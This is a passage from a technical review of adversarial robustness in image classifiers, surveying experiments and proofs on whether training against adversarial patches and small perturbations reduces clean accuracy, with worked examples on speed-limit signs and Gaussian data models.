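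*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) provides better evidence for regularization. Metzen and colleagues trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The patches were universal, meaning that one pattern had to work on many images. They covered 14% of the image and could lie over the centre. The method keeps a stock of 1,000 patches and updates them throughout training, so it never has to build a strong patch from scratch. For each image, it draws five patches at random positions, improves the most damaging one with a few gradient steps, and trains the network on the result.

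Averaged over five runs, clean accuracy rose from 55% to 59%, and accuracy under the worst of several attacks rose from 2% to 53%. Accuracy was 56.9% under a random search attack, which uses no gradients, so the robustness is unlikely to come only from gradients that are useless to an attacker. Metzen and colleagues attribute the higher clean accuracy to reduced overfitting.

They then trained the same architecture on the same images against universal small perturbations of up to 20/255, and clean accuracy fell from 55% to 48%. This is close to a direct comparison of the two kinds of attack, and it supports the view that training against patches reduces clean accuracy less.

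Metzen and colleagues' result also weakens two other explanations for why clean accuracy didn't fall. The first is that half of each training batch was clean, but their networks gained accuracy while training only on patched images. Mixing in clean images isn't sufficient either, since Rao and colleagues note that small-perturbation training still loses accuracy with the same half-and-half mix. The second is the protected centre, which Metzen and colleagues' training didn't have. However, their patches landed at random positions, so they hid the decisive part of an object only by chance, and an attacker who aims for that part is a harder test. A network with 55% accuracy also has more to gain from regularization than one with 97%.

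Li and Ji let the attack choose the patch's position on each image, including the centre, and they also trained only on attacked images. Clean accuracy on faces rose from 98.9% to 99.6%, a gain of about three of the 470 test photographs. On signs, it fell by only 0.2 points. But the robust networks were trained for much longer. The ordinary face network had 30 passes through the training data, and the robust one had 1,000 more. For signs, the robust network had 5,000 extra passes. In both cases, the longer training could have hidden some loss of clean accuracy.

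### Larger images and independent tests

In their 2026 review of earlier work, Kumar and Agarwal repeat the claim that patch training need not reduce clean accuracy. All ten networks they tested were undefended, so their results on transformers are not evidence for or against this claim. The experiments on larger images mostly used convolutional networks.

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020), in *Vax-a-Net*, defended three networks already trained on ImageNet. A separate network generated the training patches, which covered 1–25% of the image and could lie anywhere. The training loss also included clean images. They report that all three networks kept their clean accuracy, and that Inception-ResNet-v2's rose from 78.8% to 80.3%. Under one standard attack with patches covering 10% of the image, the networks' accuracy rose from 4–9% to 41–61%.

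This contrasts with the drop of about 14 points that Li and Ji found on ImageNet. Gittings and colleagues had all 1.2 million training images available, while Li and Ji used 10,000, which fits the suspicion that the small training set caused much of that drop. However, the undefended networks in *Vax-a-Net* received no additional training, which may explain part of the 1.5-point gain. The test patches were universal, randomly placed, and aimed at the same ten classes as the training patches.

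Gittings and colleagues printed a patch and photographed it 126 times on or near objects from 47 classes. The ordinary network identified the object correctly in 9 photographs, and the defended network did so in 71.

A detector can also keep its clean accuracy because it has learned little about resisting attacks. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) trained a YOLOv5 detector on equal numbers of clean and patched photographs. Mean AP over all object types barely changed, from 47.0% to 46.8%, although precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are right, fell from 74.4% to 70.9%. Training cut the share of objects missed from 62.1% to 16.2% on the patches used in training, but the trained detector still missed 58.8% when new patches were optimized against it. Lee and colleagues had made the training patches in advance, so the detector could learn to recognize those particular patterns.

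Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) made the most direct check in *Robustness Out of the Box*, running Rao and colleagues' code on a larger network, VGG16. Their test attacks used only the network's outputs to search for the patch's pattern and position. On PASCAL3D+, a set of object photographs, patch training lowered clean accuracy from 98.8% to 96.0%. Sparse-RS, a random search, still fooled the patch-trained network on 75.4% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 99.6% for ordinary training. Accuracy under attack was therefore about 24%, and the break-even attack rate was about 11%. When another attack split the same total area into eight small patches, the patch-trained network did no better than the ordinary one.

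On German signs, clean accuracy again held up, at 95.5% against 95.2%, but robustness did not. Sparse-RS succeeded on 79.4% of correctly classified signs with a patch covering only 1% of the image, leaving about 20% accuracy. Rao and colleagues had measured 89.4% accuracy under attack with a patch six times as large. The two studies used different networks, image sizes and attacks, but one likely reason for the lower accuracy is that Cosgrove and colleagues' attacks could apparently place the patch over the digits.

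They also tested CompNet, a network that classifies each part of an image as the object or something in front of it, and ignores the latter. Although it was never trained on adversarial patches, on PASCAL3D+ it had higher clean accuracy (98.2%) and a lower Sparse-RS success rate (18.0%) than patch training. On signs its clean accuracy was only 61.7%, because it confused signs that differ only in their digits. Further training, combined with an ordinary network that handled the images it was confident about, raised clean accuracy to 93.0%, but also raised the success rate of Sparse-RS from 43.9% to 75.8%.

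## Proofs that robustness can cost accuracy

Rao and colleagues preserved clean accuracy, but they did not allow patches in the centre of the image, where a patch could hide what determines the label. The best-known proofs that robustness reduces accuracy depend on an attacker with similar power, who can make an example of one class look like an ordinary example of another. In most of these proofs, the attacker can change the whole input slightly, whereas a sticker lets an attacker change a small area completely.

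### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues replaced images with a list of random numbers simple enough to analyse completely. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number agrees with the label with probability p, and the other d numbers are noisy and lean only slightly towards it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

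Here N(ηy, 1) is a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, and the weak features are independent of each other.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature alone matches the label 95% of the time, so a classifier trained only for clean accuracy will rely on the weak ones.

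Now suppose an attacker can shift every number by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, which is much smaller than the noise. The attacker subtracts 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the opposite label, so the averaging classifier's accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only x₁ stays at 95%, because a shift of 0.06 can't change the sign of +1 or −1.

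The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and ε ≥ 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the cap on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the cap is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. That classifier has higher overall accuracy than the averaging classifier once more than about 4.9% of inputs are under attack.

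The proof turns on cases where the strong feature and the weak ones point to different labels. Let s be how often the classifier gives the strong feature's answer in such a conflict, and let t be how often it contradicts both when they agree. On clean data, conflicts occur with probability 1 − p, and the strong feature is then wrong. The attack reverses the weak features, so conflicts now occur exactly when the strong feature is right. Therefore

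$$\text{clean error} = p\,t + (1-p)\,s, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} \le (1-p)\,t + p\,s$$

Because p is at least one half, the second expression is at most p/(1 − p) times the first, which proves the theorem. A sensible classifier has t = 0, so it trades clean accuracy for accuracy under attack at a fixed rate. Following the strong feature in one conflict out of five lowers clean accuracy by 1 point and raises accuracy under attack by 19 points.

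More data would not help, since the bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. The result holds only if p is less than 1, because at p = 1 the strong feature alone would give perfect accuracy with or without an attack. It also holds only if the attacker can shift all the weak features at once.

A sticker can't change every weak feature. If it covers 5% of them, the average of the other 9,500 still has the right sign 99.8% of the time, so a classifier that could locate the sticker would lose almost no accuracy by ignoring what it covers. But a sticker can change the features it covers by any amount, and these can include the strong feature, x₁. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier in this model, with slightly stronger weak features (η ≥ 4/√d), makes it rely on x₁ alone, with accuracy p against any ε below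 1. A sticker that covers x₁ can then reduce accuracy to zero. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues found that training against small perturbations gave so little protection against glasses and stickers.

A patterned garment is closer to the theorem's attacker, because it can override weak evidence all over the clothing. But the theorem doesn't describe it either, because the garment can't change evidence on the head, the hands or the background, and it can replace strong evidence on the torso as easily as weak evidence.

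The same paper's measurements on real images are consistent with the model. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.20% to 89.64% at ε = 2/255, to 86.54% at 4/255 and to 79.57% at 8/255. When half of each batch was clean, clean accuracy at 8/255 recovered to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, and the loss appeared only as the training set grew. This would happen if ignoring weak features prevents overfitting when the training set is small but discards useful information when it is larger. The same explanation fits the gain that Metzen and colleagues saw from patch training on a network with only 55% accuracy. These results don't confirm the model, because a network with too little capacity would also lose clean accuracy.

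### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of a classifier f under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that the attacker can push across its decision boundary. The equation holds for any attacker who can leave the input unchanged, so it applies to patches too. It doesn't imply a trade-off, because both terms could be zero.

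A trade-off arises when removing boundary error requires accepting natural error. To show that this can happen, Zhang and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the line between 0 and 1 and divided the line into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. An attacker who can move a point by ε can take it out of its stripe.

| Classifier | Natural error (%) | Boundary error (%) | Robust error (%) |
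|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always answers "positive" | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The trade-off in this example depends on the width of the stripes. If they were more than four times as wide as the attacker's reach, the classifier that follows them would have both the lowest robust error and the lowest natural error, so there would be no trade-off. The example therefore describes tasks in which the correct label changes within the attacker's reach. Faint perturbations of photographs probably do not change the correct label, since a picture of a cat with every pixel moved by 8/255 still plainly shows a cat. Whether a sticker can change it depends on whether some small part of the object determines the label.

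The decomposition led to a training method called TRADES, which minimizes

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{X' \in B(X,\varepsilon)} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here f(X) is a score whose sign is the classifier's answer, B(X, ε) is the set of inputs the attacker can produce from X, and φ is a penalty that grows as its argument becomes more negative. The first term penalizes wrong answers on clean inputs. The second term doesn't include the label Y, so it penalizes answers that change under attack whether or not the original answer was right.

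The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. A small λ penalises disagreement between f(X) and f(X′) heavily, and on the striped line training then tends towards the classifier that always outputs "positive". With a very large λ, the second term hardly varies and training tends towards the classifier that follows the stripes. Mądry and colleagues' min–max objective has no such parameter. Zhang and colleagues report about 57% robust accuracy for TRADES, compared with at most about 47% for a group of earlier defences in the same setting. To use the method against stickers, a developer would replace B(X, ε) with the set of patched versions of X.

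### One patch over the digit that matters

The striped line has a simple counterpart for stickers. Suppose two clean images, u and v, have different labels but are identical outside a region R, and that a single permitted patch can cover R. An attacker who starts with u can copy v's pixels into R, and the result is exactly v. A classifier that is robust at u must give u's label to everything the attacker can make from u:

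$$h(x') = y_u \;\text{ for all } x' \in P(u), \quad v \in P(u) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; h(v) = y_u \neq y_v$$

where h is the classifier and P(u) is the set of patched versions of u. It therefore mislabels the clean image v.

A "30" sign and an "80" sign photographed from the same spot in the same light differ only in the first digit. An attacker can paste a printed 8 over the 3, or a 3 over the 8. A classifier that still answers "30" when an 8 covers the 3 must also answer "30" for the genuine "80" sign, because the two pictures are the same. It can therefore be right on both clean pictures but robust on neither sign, or robust on one sign and wrong on the other. If both signs are equally common, the second option means misclassifying half of the clean pictures.

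If 90% of such signs are "30" signs, always answering "30" gives 90% clean and 90% robust accuracy, while reading the digit gives 100% clean and zero robust accuracy. More generally, if the more common sign makes up a share p of the total, a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p), the same bound as in the model with weak features. In both cases, the attack makes a clean example of one class indistinguishable from a clean example of the other.

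Two real photographs never match exactly outside the digit, so this example is an illustration, not a theorem about any dataset. A weaker statement still holds: for any region R that the patch can cover, robust accuracy can't exceed the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses only the pixels outside R. Filling R with grey before running the original classifier gives a classifier that uses only those pixels. Grey is one of the patches the attacker could have used, so on every image where the original classifier is robust, it must also classify the grey-filled version correctly.

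The German benchmark GTSRB includes speed-limit signs for 20, 30, 50, 60, 70 and 80, which all end in the same digit. If these signs were equally common and differed only in the first digit, no classifier could be robust to arbitrary changes in that digit on more than one in six of them. Real surroundings may raise this bound somewhat, since a 30 sign is more likely to be in a town.

This limit applies to robust accuracy and doesn't by itself reduce accuracy on clean images. A classifier can read the digit correctly when it is uncovered and still fail when a patch covers it. Clean accuracy falls when training pushes the classifier to be robust on these signs anyway, so a method that gave up on them could keep its clean accuracy but would leave them unprotected.

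The argument requires a patch that can cover everything that distinguishes the two classes. A sticker on a speed-limit sign can do this, but a small sticker on a stop sign can't, because a stop sign also differs from a speed-limit sign in shape, colour and lettering. Two faces differ almost everywhere, and a person in a patterned sweater differs from an empty street at the head and legs as well as the torso. The argument gives no reason to expect robustness to reduce clean accuracy in those cases, although if two patches together could turn one image into the other, no classifier can be robust at both images.

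One can also object that printing an 8 over the 3 on a "30" sign turns it into an "80" sign, at least to a human viewer. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes "relevant" perturbations, which change the true class, from "irrelevant" ones, which don't. The usual definition of robust accuracy keeps the original label in both cases. If the correct label were based on the altered image instead, "80" would be the right answer and the conflict would disappear.

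In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes to images that altered their class according to human labellers. Models that were provably robust to changes of that size kept their original answers, which counts as success under the usual definition of robustness even though those answers no longer matched the human labels.

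The usual definition seems better for road signs, since the legal limit is still 30 whatever someone has stuck on the sign. However, it assumes a stronger attacker than most experiments do. For example, people could still read the stop sign that Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on. The one-patch argument does not apply to an attacker who must leave the digits legible.

### Full control over a few coordinates

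Among general theorems, the one in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) covers the attack most like a sticker. The attacker may choose any k of an input's d numbers and set them to any value. The data again come from two normal distributions, one for each label, with opposite means. The researchers scaled them so that the best classifier misclassifies 15.9% of clean inputs.

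Any linear classifier fails completely as soon as k = 1, because one sufficiently extreme value outweighs all the others. Delgosha and colleagues therefore designed a classifier that first discards coordinates that would do more harm than good under attack. It then multiplies each remaining coordinate by a weight, sorts the products, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. They proved that when the coordinates are independent, no classifier does better than this one in the limit of large d.

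Whether there is a trade-off depends on how the evidence is distributed over the coordinates. If the evidence is spread evenly, there is a sharp threshold near k = √d. Below it, the attack has almost no effect and robustness does not reduce accuracy, while above it no classifier does better than guessing. Other distributions of evidence have no such threshold, and accuracy and robustness trade off gradually. *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the √d threshold beyond normally distributed noise.

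The 10,000 weak features from the earlier example show where the square root comes from. If each feature casts one vote for the label that matches its sign, the correct label leads by about 239 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 100. Reversing one vote changes the lead by two, so an attacker can erase the average lead by reversing about 120 correct votes. That is only 1.2% of the features, and 120 is close to √10,000 = 100.

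Taken literally, this threshold would rule out any defence against ordinary stickers. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The square root is 388, or about 129 pixels, and a sticker covering 5% of the picture is nearly 20 times as large. Yet Gittings and colleagues' patch-trained networks did far better than guessing on ImageNet photographs with patches covering 10% of the picture.

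The theorem's assumptions explain the mismatch. Its threshold requires each coordinate to carry very little evidence, independently of the others, while objects in photographs have large, redundant parts. The theorem also assumes the attacker can pick the most useful coordinates anywhere in the input, but a sticker covers a single block of pixels, and a classifier can exploit that restriction.

### Limits from uncertain labels

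Some images don't have a single correct label. *CIFAR-10H*, a set of fresh human labels for CIFAR-10 images, shows that people can give uncertain labels to more than a third of them. The resulting minimum error for any classifier is the Bayes error:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,1 - \max_k\, P(y = k \mid x)\Big]$$

Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that robustness raises the minimum error a classifier can achieve, because a robust classifier must give every image in a neighbourhood the same label. Suppose one blurred picture is a cat with probability 90%, and a similar, equally common picture is a dog with probability 80%. The best classifier labels the first "cat" and the second "dog", and is right 85% of the time. If an attacker can turn either picture into the other, a robust classifier must give both the same label. The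 better choice is "cat", which is right 55% of the time.

By one calculation, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%. The best published methods had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so this limit would leave little room for improvement. But the formula requires the probability of every label for every possible image, which nobody knows, so the figure is only as accurate as the estimate of the data distribution used to calculate it. Networks with 95.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 exist, so uncertain labels alone can account for at most about 4 of the 32.5 points between the limit and 100%. The rest must come from neighbourhoods that contain images of different classes, and researchers dispute how often that happens in real photographs.

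*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), by the same two researchers, studies a weaker requirement, which allows a share κ of the neighbourhood to receive a different answer. The ceiling on accuracy rises with κ. The paper cites a loss of clean accuracy of about 5% for training with κ = 0.1, compared with about 35% for certified training.

The weaker requirement suits random disturbances such as camera noise. It offers little protection against someone who designs a sticker, because that person will search for the small share of patterns on which the requirement allows the model to fail. For example, when Rao and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with randomly coloured patches, the models gained almost no protection against adversarial ones.

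The general argument also applies to stickers if an image's neighbourhood is defined as the set of its patched versions. A sticker that can hide the only informative digit puts images of different classes in the same neighbourhood, while a sticker that covers part of a face usually does not. The 67.49% figure does not apply to stickers because it is for small perturbations.

### Trade-offs that remain with unlimited data

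Two theoretical results from 2026 show that the trade-off has causes besides a lack of data. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a simplified transformer that reads labelled examples of a new task and then classifies one more input. An attacker can move that input by a limited straight-line distance (an ℓ2 bound). Each task's inputs again come from two normal distributions with opposite means.

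Kumano proved that adversarial training leaves a fixed loss of clean accuracy even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples per task. The loss occurs exactly when the attack size is above zero and the informative features have at least two different variances. The formula for the best weights shows why. If feature i has mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ, and the features are independent, then

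$$w_i^{\text{clean}} \propto \frac{\mu_i}{v_i}, \qquad w_i^{\text{robust}} \propto \frac{\mu_i}{v_i + \tau}$$

where τ grows with the size of the attack. A faint feature with very little noise is excellent evidence on clean data, but a small push can reverse it, so the robust classifier gives it less weight.

For example, let one feature have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Each is equally informative on its own. If the attacker can move the input by 0.37, the formula gives these accuracies:

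| Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 99.8 | 58 |
| Best under attack | 98.3 | 95 |

Using the robust weights lowers clean accuracy by about 1.5 points, and they give higher overall accuracy once more than about 4% of inputs are attacked. If both features had the same variance, the standard and robust weights would point in the same direction and no clean accuracy would be lost. A more complex model than the transformer would not avoid the loss, because the robust weights are the best that any classifier could use on such data.

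Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on real photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, but the standard deviation across five runs was nearly 4 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

The theorem assumes that some features are reliable but easy to change, and that the attacker's total change is limited. A sticker breaks the second assumption because it can drastically change the few pixels it covers. A distance limit loose enough to allow this might also let the attacker cancel the whole difference between the classes, which the theorem rules out.

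An older proof suggests that the first step towards robustness may sacrifice little accuracy. In *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) studied a classifier that divides the range of a single measurement into intervals. They proved that, under mild conditions, the most accurate boundaries are not the least sensitive ones. Because accuracy peaks at the most accurate boundaries, a small shift from them reduces sensitivity in proportion to the shift but reduces accuracy only in proportion to its square. However, their sensitivity refers to changes in the whole distribution of measurements, not to an attack on one image.

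The other 2026 result is in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026). For a wide range of attack sizes, no classifier's error can shrink at the fastest possible rate both on clean inputs and under attack as the number of training examples n grows. These rates are for the worst case over a broad family of distributions, and each error is measured as the excess over the best possible clean error.

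In their worked example, with one-dimensional inputs and an attack size of n^(−1/2), the best robust excess error shrinks like n^(−3/8). For a classifier that also achieves the best clean rate, it shrinks only like n^(−1/3). The two differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 for a million examples, ignoring constants. This trade-off is mild because both errors still go to zero as n grows.

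The trade-off arises much as it does on the striped line. Where the more likely label switches back and forth over short distances, a classifier can ignore the switches and lose some clean accuracy, or follow them and remain vulnerable near each one. The proof therefore needs many inputs whose labels are close to 50–50, and it needs inputs of every kind to occur, including those between the classes. In the worst case, attacks reduce accuracy even when the distribution is known exactly, but Zhang, Peng and Yang do not show that photographs resemble the worst case. Their attacker, too, moves the whole input by a limited distance.

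Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for the same kind of attacker. They allow classifiers of any complexity and compare the decision boundary of the most robust one with that of the most accurate one. For an attack of size ε, the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, so the accuracy lost to robustness disappears as the attack shrinks.

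This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs. The theorem holds the data fixed while ε shrinks, but the stripes in the striped-line example narrow with ε. The theorem also requires one class to become clearly more likely away from the boundary, which rules out the wide zones of near-even labels in the minimax result. Morris and colleagues describe the result for the model with one strong feature and many weak ones as limited to linear classifiers, but its proof covers every classifier. Their bound doesn't apply to that model because the attack must be at least 2η, so it can't shrink while the data stay the same.

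The guarantee is also very loose for images. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and a small colour photograph has thousands. With finite data, the theorem requires roughly ε^(−Cd) training examples, where d is the number of dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is between 10^15 and 10^30.

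## Proofs that robustness and accuracy can coexist

The proofs that robustness reduces accuracy assume an attacker who can make an input of one class look like an input of another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) took measurements on standard image datasets and found that faint perturbations are too small to do this. They also proved that if the classes are far enough apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The proof is sound, but it implies less about new photographs than it seems to.

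### A classifier built from distances

Suppose any two images with different labels are more than 2r apart. For small perturbations, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel. The classifier finds the distance from its input x to the nearest image of each class and answers with the nearest class:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}\big(x, X^{(i)}\big)$$

Here X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all possible images of class i, including those that nobody has photographed. A clean image of class y is at distance zero from its own class and more than 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by at most r, to x′, each of these distances changes by at most r. Therefore

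$$\mathrm{dist}\big(x', X^{(y)}\big) \;\le\; r \;<\; \mathrm{dist}\big(x', X^{(j)}\big) \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

and the answer stays the same. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 100%.

The distances in this construction, divided by r, are Lipschitz with constant 1/r, which means that moving the input by a distance t changes each of these scaled distances by at most t/r. Yang and colleagues conclude that a network can be robust without losing accuracy if its scores change slowly near the data and switch from one class to another in the empty space between classes.

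The theorem doesn't contradict the proofs of a trade-off, because those proofs use data that violate the theorem's assumption. In the data model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, for instance, the two classes overlap.

### Distances between real images

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between differently labelled images in four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels). Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The theorem applies to an attack of size ε if the smallest distance exceeds 2ε. As a check, they repeated the measurement after giving every image a random label.

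| Dataset | 2ε for the usual ε | Real labels, within training set | Real labels, test to training | Random labels, within training set | Random labels, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

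With real labels, all four datasets pass once a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels are removed. CIFAR-10 would pass even at ε = 26/255, more than three times the usual 8/255.

However, MNIST and CIFAR-10 also pass this test when their labels are random, so by the same theorem a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for the randomly labeled images too. The test therefore mainly shows that individual images are far apart, which is a much weaker result than showing that the classes are far apart.

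The average distances support this reading. On average, a CIFAR-10 test image is 0.479 from the nearest training image of another class and 0.475 from the nearest one with a different label when labels are assigned at random. With ten random labels, the nearest training image has a different label about nine times out of ten, so 0.475 is close to the distance to the nearest training image overall. A typical test image is therefore at most slightly closer to its own class than to the others. A classifier that relied only on these pixel distances to the training images would often be wrong.

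Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover samples, not the whole distribution. To check that ordinary networks can represent a robust and accurate classifier, they trained some on data that included the test images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 100.00% and robust accuracy 99.99%. This shows that the architecture can be accurate and robust on these images, but not how the network would do on new ones. It also doesn't refute Zhang and Sun's estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%, because that estimate concerns the whole distribution.

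### Why trained networks fall short

Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons why training doesn't produce the classifier that the theorem shows is possible. Some methods leave the network's scores changing too fast near the data. Others slow this change, but the network does much worse on new images than on its training images.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training produced a network whose scores changed so steeply around test images that its measured Lipschitz constant was 426, and its robust accuracy was zero. Adversarial training reduced the constant to 26 and produced a network that, under attack, classified about 93% of its training images correctly but only 43.5% of the test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images, compared with 93.8% on test images for ordinary training.

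If poor generalization causes the trade-off, standard remedies for it should help. Yang and colleagues combined dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, with Zhang and colleagues' TRADES, which penalizes predictions that change under attack. On SVHN, adding dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, leaving a gap of 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the gap was still 7.4 points. These figures come from single training runs and a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack lowered the robust accuracy on SVHN from 62.4% to 57.1%. Poor generalization explains part of the trade-off, but dropout removes only a little of it on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset.

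### A separation condition for patches

The distance argument also applies to stickers if distance is measured in patches. The following example illustrates the logic and is not a result about any dataset.

Suppose the attacker can overwrite any one region from a permitted set, such as all 8 × 8 pixel squares. As before, P(u) is the set of patched versions of an image u. If two images u and v have different labels and some picture belongs to both P(u) and P(v), no classifier can be robust at both images, because it would have to give that picture two labels.

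Such a picture exists exactly when two permitted regions, R and S, together cover every pixel in which u and v differ. To build it, take u and copy v's pixels into R. The result differs from u only inside R, and from v only inside S, so one patch is enough to reach it from either side. Conversely, any picture within one patch of both images matches u outside one region and v outside another, so u and v must agree outside the two. The condition for robustness at both images is therefore

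$$P(u) \cap P(v) = \varnothing \iff u \text{ and } v \text{ differ outside } R \cup S \text{ for all permitted } R, S$$

If every pair of differently labelled images meets this condition, a perfect classifier exists. It gives each picture the label of any clean image from which one patch could have produced it, and the condition guarantees that all such images have the same label. This is the theorem of Yang and colleagues, except that the distance between two images is the smallest number of permitted patches that cover all their differences. An attacker can move any image by a distance of one, so images with different labels must be more than two apart to prevent patches from making them identical.

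A pair of images with different labels that are exactly two patches apart limits the robust accuracy a classifier can achieve without limiting its clean accuracy. Suppose roads have only two speed limits, 25 and 40, on signs that look identical except for the digits, and a patch can cover one digit. A 4 over the 2 turns "25" into "45", and a 5 over the 0 turns "40" into "45". Any label a classifier assigns to "45" is wrong for at least one of the two signs, so if both are equally common, robust accuracy can't exceed 50%.

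A classifier that outputs "40" only when it detects both a 4 and a 0, and "25" otherwise, classifies every clean sign correctly. It is also robust on every 25 sign, since one patch can't supply both digits. Its clean accuracy is 100% and its robust accuracy is 50%, each the highest possible.

More generally, a classifier can have both perfect clean accuracy and the highest possible robust accuracy if no single patch can turn a clean image into a clean image with a different label. Such a classifier can be built by taking one with the highest possible robust accuracy and correcting its answer on every clean image it gets wrong. The corrections don't reduce its robustness, because wherever it was robust, the attacker could reach only clean images with the same label, which it already classified correctly. If a single patch can change the label, for example by replacing a 3 with an 8, robustness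 on one sign forces an error on a clean picture of the other. The same distinction applies to small perturbations, where classes between ε and 2ε apart limit robust accuracy but don't require any loss of clean accuracy.

A trained network may still lose clean accuracy in the two-patch case. Adversarial training penalizes errors on either sign, and a network of limited size may learn to distinguish the two signs less clearly as a result.

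The two-patch condition is also far too easy to meet if applied literally to photographs. Camera noise makes any two photographs differ almost everywhere, so nearly every dataset would meet it, even with random labels. In practice, the part of the scene outside two patches needs to identify the class in new photographs. Two small stickers leave most of a stop sign's outline or most of a face visible, but they can hide both digits of a speed limit.

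### Correct extra examples can raise clean error

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain how a shortage of training data can cause a trade-off even when a perfect classifier exists and the model can represent it. Raghunathan (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, had already shown this trade-off in a convex problem, where failed optimization can't be the cause because training always finds the best solution.

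Their simplest example is a regression with three input features and one training example. The following numbers are one instance of it. Let the true rule be

$$y = 2x_1 + 0\,x_2 + 2x_3$$

and let the attacker add or subtract (1, 1, −1). The true answer doesn't change, because 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. The features are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variance 1 for x₁ and 9 for x₂.

The single training example is (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learning method returns the smallest, (0, 0, 2). Robust training adds the attacked example (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 2. The first two weights must now add up to 2, and they are smallest when they are equal, so the result is (1, 1, 2).

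The new weights are immune to the attack, and the first weight is closer to its true value. But the second weight has moved from its true value of 0 to 1, and x₂ varies so much that this error outweighs the improvement in the first.

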